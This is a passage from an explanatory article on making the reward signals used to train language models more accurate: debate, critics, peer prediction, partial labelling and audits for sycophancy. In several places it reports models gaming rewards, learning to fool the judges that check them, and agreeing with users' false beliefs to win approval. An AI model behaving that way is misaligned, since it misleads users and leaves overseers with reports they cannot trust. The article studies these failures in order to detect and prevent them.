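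An outside judge may have the same preferences. In a separate experiment with general instructions, training with the self-praise bonus rather than without it lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 33.3 to 23.7, but raised its score on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares answers, from 8.5 to 10.5. Gupta and Joshi report a similar problem in a study by Liu and colleagues, where policies trained with reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge used to check them.

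### Help from critics

A *critic* is a model that looks for errors in an answer or a verdict and shows them to the person judging it. In Huang's study, the specialists first checked the claims alone. An AI agent then acted as a critic by searching the literature and giving its own verdict with evidence. When the two disagreed, the specialist decided whether the agent's evidence was stronger. The specialists' accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4% with the first agent, then to 85.3% and 90.9% in two further rounds with better agents.

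The first agent was right on about 73% of the hidden tests, so the specialists and the agent did better together than either did alone. We inferred the counts below from the published percentages.

| Before the agent's help | Number of claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
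| Both right | 64 | 64 |

The specialists usually recognised which side had the better evidence. The agent misled them on four claims, about one in six of those that they had initially got right and it got wrong. When both were wrong, the specialists never found the mistake, so a critic that shares the experts' misconception doesn't help. No group rechecked the claims without an agent, so part of the improvement may come from looking at them again.

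Rewarding a critic model whenever an expert accepts its criticism is another way of training on approval, and the model may learn to make plausible criticisms instead of correct ones. DeepSeek's check on whether reported faults exist, described earlier, addresses this problem for proofs, but for ordinary claims the expert needs evidence they can open and read.

### Debate before a judge

In a *debate*, two people or models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between them. Researchers often compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. A chatbot that defends its own answer to a user resembles a consultant.

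*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested how well judges could answer questions about a story they hadn't read, using either a debate or a single adviser who had read it. Guessing would have been right half the time. Judges reached 84% accuracy after debates between people and 74% with a single human adviser. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. When AI models argued instead, accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for a single adviser. That difference was not significant, partly because the models of the time argued poorly for wrong answers.

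In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), researchers made language models more persuasive by selecting the arguments that judges found most convincing. Language models acting as judges became less accurate when a single adviser grew more persuasive, but more accurate when both sides of a debate did. Rewarding a lone model for convincing people can thus favour falsehoods, while the same reward in a debate can favour the truth if true answers are easier to defend.

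Debate may help mainly by showing the judge evidence for both answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the judge was 68% accurate with a single adviser. With two opposing advisers who never saw each other's arguments, the judge was around 77% accurate, which is close to the accuracy with a debate. Either the models in the debates didn't rebut each other well, or the judge didn't benefit from the rebuttals.

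That suggests a safeguard that takes less work than a full debate. Before a person rates an answer, a developer can show them the best case for a competing one. But the person's approval still determines the reward. A judge who already believes a falsehood may find the side that defends it more convincing, and if both sides argue for wrong answers, the judge cannot pick a correct one.

### Paying people when nobody knows the answer

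When a developer has many raters but no expert who can mark their work, it can use *peer prediction*, which pays each rater according to how well their report predicts another rater's. Suppose two raters check the same answer independently. The developer uses the first rater's report to calculate the probability that the second will report an error, then pays the first according to the accuracy of that forecast, for instance with a Brier score. If the second rater is honest and the developer knows how the two raters' findings are related, a false report from the first leads to a worse forecast and so, on average, to lower pay. Paying raters for agreeing with the majority would instead encourage them to report what they expect others to say.

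Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know that relationship. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. Someone who chooses answer k earns

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the share of people who choose answer j, $y_j$ is the person's own prediction of that share, and $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

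For example, suppose an organiser asks many people whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. 65% say yes and predict that 90% will say yes. The other 35% know that the capital is Canberra and that the mistake is common, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The organiser pays a $10 fee plus $10 for each point.

| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 65% | 35% |
| Geometric mean of predictions | 82.4% | 14.7% |
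| Points for the answer | −0.24 | 0.87 |
| Points for the prediction | −0.23 | −0.01 |
| Payment | $5.36 | $18.62 |

The correct answer, no, earns more points even though only a minority give it, because it is more common than people predicted. Those who say yes still had no reason to expect a gain from lying. Suppose everyone starts with the belief that there is a 70% chance that Sydney is the capital, in which case 97% of people would say yes, and a 30% chance that it isn't, in which case 65% would. These beliefs lead to the predictions above. Before seeing the results, someone who thinks the answer is yes expects about 0.01 points for saying yes and about −0.8 for saying no.

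Honesty pays under several assumptions. There must be many respondents, they must start from the same beliefs about how opinions vary, and each person's own opinion must change what they expect others to think. Everyone must want to maximise their average payment and expect the others to be honest. If all the reviewers in a peer-prediction scheme instead agree to mark every answer correct, a reviewer who breaks the agreement may lose money.

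More importantly, these payments reward honest opinions, which can be wrong. If no reviewer knew that Australia's capital was Canberra, no payment could reveal it. The developer also ends up measuring approval again if it asks which answer is better instead of which is true, since people can honestly report that they liked the flattering one. Even if the developer asks which answer is true, reviewers who notice that one is flattering could coordinate their reports around that shared impression.

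Internal Coherence Maximization, described earlier, applies a related idea to training language models by scoring a set of labels partly on how well they predict one another. But it pays nobody, and because all its predictions come from one model, it lacks the independent observations that peer prediction relies on. Using several models as respondents would help little if they shared many mistakes, as the nine judges in Kohli's study did.

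### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses disagreement among raters instead of payments. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The system learns from past ratings who tends to disagree, using a model of the form

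$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

This predicts user u's rating of note n. The average rating is μ, and $i_u$ measures how generously the user rates. The product $f_u f_n$ measures the support a note receives because its viewpoint matches the user's, and $i_n$ is the note's remaining helpfulness. Whether a note appears depends mainly on $i_n$.

Suppose the raters fall into two camps, with $f_u$ equal to 1 in one and −1 in the other. If 90% of the first camp and 20% of the second approve of a note, its average across the camps is 55%, and the viewpoint term accounts for the 35 points on either side. If 60% of each camp approves of another note, its average is 60% and its viewpoint term is zero. The second note scores higher even if the first camp has four times as many raters, in which case 76% of all raters would approve of the first note and 60% of the second.

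Agreement across camps still doesn't establish that a note is correct. In the earlier invented example, users with a false belief approved 65% of answers that endorsed it and 40% of corrections. Suppose other users who know little about the subject rate the same answers, and approve 59% of endorsements and 78% of corrections. Averaging the two groups equally gives 62% for endorsements and 59% for corrections, so the false answers still score higher. If the other users instead know enough to check the facts and approve only 10% of endorsements, their knowledge reverses the result, and corrections score 59% to about 38% for endorsements.

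The rule can also keep an accurate note hidden because one camp dislikes it, and it won't stop a misconception that both camps share. The camps reflect the main divisions in past ratings, which may be unrelated to a user's false belief about, say, diet.

In 2025, X began letting AI models write notes, while people continued to rate them. Those ratings could also be used to reward the model that wrote the note. The method would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because usually only the user sees the conversation. A developer would need the user's consent to show the answer to other people, who would rate its accuracy without being told what the user hoped to hear.

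## How much outside checking is needed, and how should signals be combined?

Expert verdicts, formal proofs and answer keys take effort to produce, while a majority vote among a model's own answers takes only computation. Because training on majority votes alone usually collapses in long runs, several teams have tested how little outside checking is enough to prevent this. The amount needed depends heavily on how training uses the unchecked answers.

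### Buying labels for a fifth of the problems

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on about 17,400 mathematics problems, using the correct answers to at most 20% of the problems in each batch. Their method, CARE, takes eight answers to each problem and uses two small classifiers to decide how to handle the problem, based on the model's activations, the lengths of the answers and the spread of the votes.

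1. One classifier estimates the chance that the majority answer is right. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the quarter of problems with the highest estimates keep the majority answer as their label. The lower the estimate, the less weight the problem gets.
2. The other classifier estimates how much a correct label would change training on each remaining problem. CARE buys labels for the problems with the highest estimates, until it has spent the 20% budget.
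3. Training ignores the other 55% of problems.
4. The new labels also train the two classifiers.

The change in step 2 is the distance $\|A - \tilde A\|$ between the answers' advantages under the true label and under the majority label. Suppose four of the eight answers share a wrong result. If three of the others are correct, the distance is about 5.3, because those three have positive advantages under the true label and negative ones under the majority label. If none is correct, all eight answers get the same reward under the true label, so their advantages are zero and the distance is only about 2.8. A label is therefore most useful where the model often finds the right answer but a wrong one is more common.

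The table shows the 8B model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Source of the labels | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.4 |
| Majority votes only | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 35.5 |
| True answers for the 20% with the most scattered results, votes for the rest | 36.9 |
| True answers for the 20% where they change most, votes for the rest | 39.5 |
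| CARE | 43.6 |
| True answers for every problem | 44.6 |

Buying labels at random was no better than buying none. Choosing problems well explains only part of CARE's advantage. The run that scored 39.5 fell well short of CARE even though it used the answer key, which no real developer would have, to find the problems where a label would make the most difference. The main difference is that this run trained on the majority answer for all the other problems, while CARE ignored the doubtful ones. The other selection methods also improved when Wang and colleagues left out the problems without true labels.

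CARE came within 1 point of full labelling on the smallest model (25.7 against 26.7) but fell 4 points short on the middle one (37.1 against 41.1). The labelling budget may also be larger than it sounds, because training went through the problems twice and different ones could be labelled each time. Up to 40% of the problems may therefore have received a label.

Checking a fifth of the problems requires about 3,500 labels per pass. If each label took 25 minutes, the time specialists needed to check a research claim, one pass would take about 1,450 hours. One label is enough to grade every answer to a mathematics problem, but each new biography contains new claims that must be checked.

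### Requiring a proof of the majority answer

Mathematics also allows an outside check that needs no labels. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight answers to each problem, took the most common result and had an automatic system try to prove it in Lean. If the proof succeeded, the answers with that result earned a reward. Testing only one result per problem reduces the number of proofs to attempt.

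If no proof is found, the simplest rule gives every answer a reward of 0, but then GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. The team's alternative uses rewards that add up to zero, slightly penalising the majority result and favouring the more common of the remaining results. For example, if four answers share an unproved result, three share another and one stands alone, the four get about −0.003 each, the three get 0.086 each and the last gets −0.248.

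The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof required, otherwise 0 | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof required, otherwise the alternative | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

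Requiring a proof can help because a wrong majority answer usually earns no reward, so training can't keep reinforcing it. The check doesn't have to be perfect, since 15.5% of the answers this system accepted were wrong, as mentioned earlier, and it also failed to confirm 12% of the correct ones. The alternative reward's benefit is harder to explain, because it promotes the runner-up without evidence that the runner-up is right. It may help mainly by keeping the model's answers varied, which leaves more chances for a correct one to win a later vote.

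Another result suggests caution about small differences. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority result when no proof appeared. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored only 28.26, and they conclude that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse. By their formula, however, this rule rewards the majority result whether or not a proof exists, so it is the same as ordinary majority voting, which scored 32.64. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, the gap of more than 4 points shows how much scores can vary between training runs. Requiring a proof with the alternative reward beat majority voting on all three models, but giving 0 instead beat it on only two. The difference between 35.40 and 35.56 is far too small to mean anything.

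### Why a poor checker can help as a weight

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) used a much weaker check in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. A small language model turned each answer's reasoning into a Python program, ran it and compared the output with the answer. Only 25–39% of the answers that passed were correct. The team gave each passing answer more weight in a majority vote, typically five votes instead of one, rather than rewarding it directly.

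This beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. Most of the gains were under 3 points, but a small mathematics model had the largest, rising from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024. Discarding every answer that failed the check worked less well and could be worse than not checking.

Two invented questions, each with 100 answers, show why.

| | Correct result | Most common wrong result |
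|---|---|---|
| **Question A:** all answers | 20 | 30 |
| Answers that pass | 10 | 6 |
| Votes when a pass counts five times | 60 | 54 |
| **Question B:** all answers | 40 | 15 |
| Answers that pass | 0 | 4 |
| Votes when a pass counts five times | 40 | 31 |

On question A, suppose 10 of the other 50 answers also pass, each with a different wrong result. Then only 10 of the 26 passing answers (38%) are correct. But the checker accepts half of the correct answers and a fifth of the wrong ones, so J is 0.3, and the extra votes reverse the outcome of the vote. On question B, the correct answers fail because the checker can't turn their method into code. Discarding the answers that fail would leave only the wrong result, while weighting still lets the 40 correct answers win.

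Weighting votes by an outside check works best when the check is reliable. On logic puzzles, where an exact solver tested the answers, majority voting lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while weighted voting raised it to 78.5%. Liao and colleagues found that using a very weak checking model made the labels less stable than those from a plain vote.

### How often a trusted checker must step in

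The outside check in these experiments corrects a vote that is sometimes wrong. More checking is necessary when the policy can exploit a fault in the easily computed reward. In the experiments with decimal sums by Egashira and colleagues, using a faultless checker on one step in ten was enough to cure plateaus, but preventing a collapse took one step in two, according to Gupta and Joshi.

The difference probably comes from how the faulty steps between trusted ones affect the policy. On a plateau, the faulty checker accepts almost everything, so the answers in a group earn equal rewards and the faulty steps hardly change the policy. The few trusted steps then determine what it learns. In a collapse, the faulty steps reinforce made-up results, and nine of them can undo the effect of one trusted step. When every other step is trusted, the trigger earns an undeserved reward only half the time.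 In another of their experiments, the policy didn't exploit the harmful word at all when the word was rewarded at that rate.

Checking has to start early in training. Once nearly all of the model's answers are wrong, even a perfect checker gives almost all of them a reward of 0, and GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that all get the same reward.

The amount of outside checking needed depends on the reward. Labels for a fifth of the problems can be enough if training ignores doubtful answers, but half of all steps may need checking if the proxy reward pushes the policy towards errors.

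### Three ways to combine accuracy with preference

A chatbot should also be clear, polite and useful, and preference ratings contain information about these qualities. The simplest way to include them is a *weighted sum*. If a is 1 for an answer the checker accepts and 0 otherwise, and p is a preference score from 0 to 1, the reward is

$$r = w\,a + (1-w)\,p$$

The reward for long factual answers that added a relevance term to precision has this form. An alternative is to make accuracy a *condition* for any preference reward:

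$$r = a\,(1 + p)$$

The 1 in the brackets gives every accepted answer a score of at least 1, even if nobody likes it. In this invented example, a user holds a false belief, and the weighted sum gives accuracy a weight of 0.3.

| Answer | Accuracy | Preference | Weighted sum | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and tactful | 1 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
| Correct but blunt | 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
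| Wrong and flattering | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks the flattering falsehood above the blunt correction, while the condition ranks the falsehood last. Raising the accuracy weight w above about 0.41 would fix the order in this table, but it wouldn't help on questions the model always gets wrong. If every answer in a group has an accuracy of 0, only the preference scores differ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the preference weight 1 − w, so the most pleasing wrong answer gets the same advantage whether w is 0.3 or 0.99. The condition gives all these answers a reward of 0, so training neither reinforces nor discourages them.

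The condition causes problems when the checker rejects correct answers. Suppose it rejects half of the correct answers that come with an explanation, because it can't find the result in the text, but only 5% of correct bare answers. If people rate explained answers at 0.7 and bare ones at 0.2, the condition gives explained answers 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.85 on average and bare ones 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14, so the policy learns to stop explaining. The weighted sum would favour explained answers, which would score 0.64 against about 0.43 for bare ones.

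The condition also fails when a checker accepts too many wrong answers. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 83% of wrong ones, the flattering falsehood earns an average of 0.83 × 1.9 ≈ 1.58, while the blunt correction earns 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. A positive J isn't enough here, because the preference score multiplies the value of each false positive. A strict condition therefore suits checkers that rarely make either kind of error. For a checker that mostly rejects correct answers, a sum does less harm, much as weighting votes did less harm than discarding answers.

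Developers can also use the two rewards in separate stages. DeepSeek did this in part, adding preference rewards only near the end of R1's training. The order matters because, in the earlier example of training on approval, a model that rarely endorsed the false belief before training hardly changed. Training for accuracy first can therefore limit the damage from a later preference stage, provided it has made the model endorse false beliefs less often on the same kinds of question.

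Under any of these arrangements, a new reward can weaken the effect of the others, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

### Does accuracy training carry over to questions nobody checks?

Some skills carry over. In the *JURY-RL* experiments, training only on mathematics with true answers raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, from 33.6 to 39.4. But the same kind of training lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's instruction-following score from 54.4 to 50.2.

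The earlier results on facts and calibration are mixed. DeepSeek-R1's long answers were less accurate than those of its counterpart without the extra reasoning training, and rewarding only correct answers slightly worsened a model's calibration on unfamiliar datasets. Adding a Brier score to the reward or training on forecasts improved calibration on other tasks. These results suggest that a model is more likely to express its uncertainty accurately on other tasks if its reward measures stated confidence.

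Damage can also spread. Gupta and Joshi cite a run by Cai and colleagues in which a noisy checker, with no correction for its errors, lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

All of these tests use neutral questions. A model that gives the right date in a quiz may still agree with a user who insists on a different one. Ordinary mathematics problems don't train it to resist this pressure, because no answer is more pleasing than the others. The model could learn to answer accurately when a prompt looks like an exam but agree with the user in conversation.

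*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) studied sycophancy on a task with known answers. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with it earned s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how suggestible the evaluator was. If s is spread evenly over that range, agreeing also earns 1 on average, so a model without information about s earns no more on average by rejecting a wrong answer.

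In the main condition, the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers set this value to zero, which had not appeared in training. The model then agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the information and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled values. Results varied widely between runs, and three of the nine runs still produced sycophantic models.

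The method still needs a correctness signal, because the reward depended on knowing which sums were wrong. The reward also already favoured honesty whenever s was below 1. Harris and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of sum, so their result covers a stricter evaluator but not a new subject.

A developer could test transfer more directly by training a model on mathematics problems that include mistaken suggestions from users, rewarding only correct answers, and then measuring how often the model agrees with false beliefs about history or health. Comparing it with a second model trained on the same problems without the suggestions would show whether practice at disagreeing reduces that agreement.

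### How to audit a reward

The accuracy of a model's reward can't be judged from its test scores, so Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the two separately. Gupta and Joshi advise developers to measure a checker's error rates at the start and end of training, and also to record a trusted reward alongside the one used for training. Measuring only at the start and end can reveal a problem too late. In one majority-vote run they describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

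To detect rewards for sycophancy, an audit also has to include users who are wrong:

1. Before training, collect questions whose answers experts or reliable records have confirmed. Write each one in three versions: neutral, with a user who suggests the right answer, and with a user who suggests a wrong one.
2. At regular intervals, sample the current policy's answers to all three versions. Score them with the training reward and, separately, against the trusted answers.
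3. Calculate FP, FN and J for each version. Do the same for questions on which the policy's most common answer is wrong.
4. Read the wrong answers that earned a reward and look for shared features, such as a phrase, a format or agreement with the user.
5. Keep these questions out of training. If they also help decide when to stop, use a fresh set for the final measurement.

For a reward that isn't simply yes or no, a developer can replace J with the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one. A developer can also rephrase answers without changing their content and check whether the reward changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43% of a policy's reward gain disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers, which means much of the gain came from style.

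The number of trusted labels determines how precisely the audit can measure J. If the sample contains $n_w$ wrong answers and $n_c$ correct ones, all independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{FP}(1-\text{FP})}{n_w} + \frac{\text{FN}(1-\text{FN})}{n_c}}$$

In the invented example from the first section, feedback from users with a false belief had an FP of 0.65 and an FN of 0.60, so J was −0.25. With 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the standard error is about 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.38 to −0.12. This establishes that the reward favours wrong answers. But if only one prompt in 50 contains a false belief, a random sample of 1,000 answers would include about 20 such cases, and the interval would run from about −0.67 to 0.17, which includes zero. The developer should therefore collect these cases deliberately.

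Averages can also hide losses on individual questions. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of majority voting in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, although average accuracy stayed level or rose. An audit should track each question over time. If J falls below zero for users who are wrong, the developer should stop using the reward on those prompts, even if the reward still looks accurate overall.
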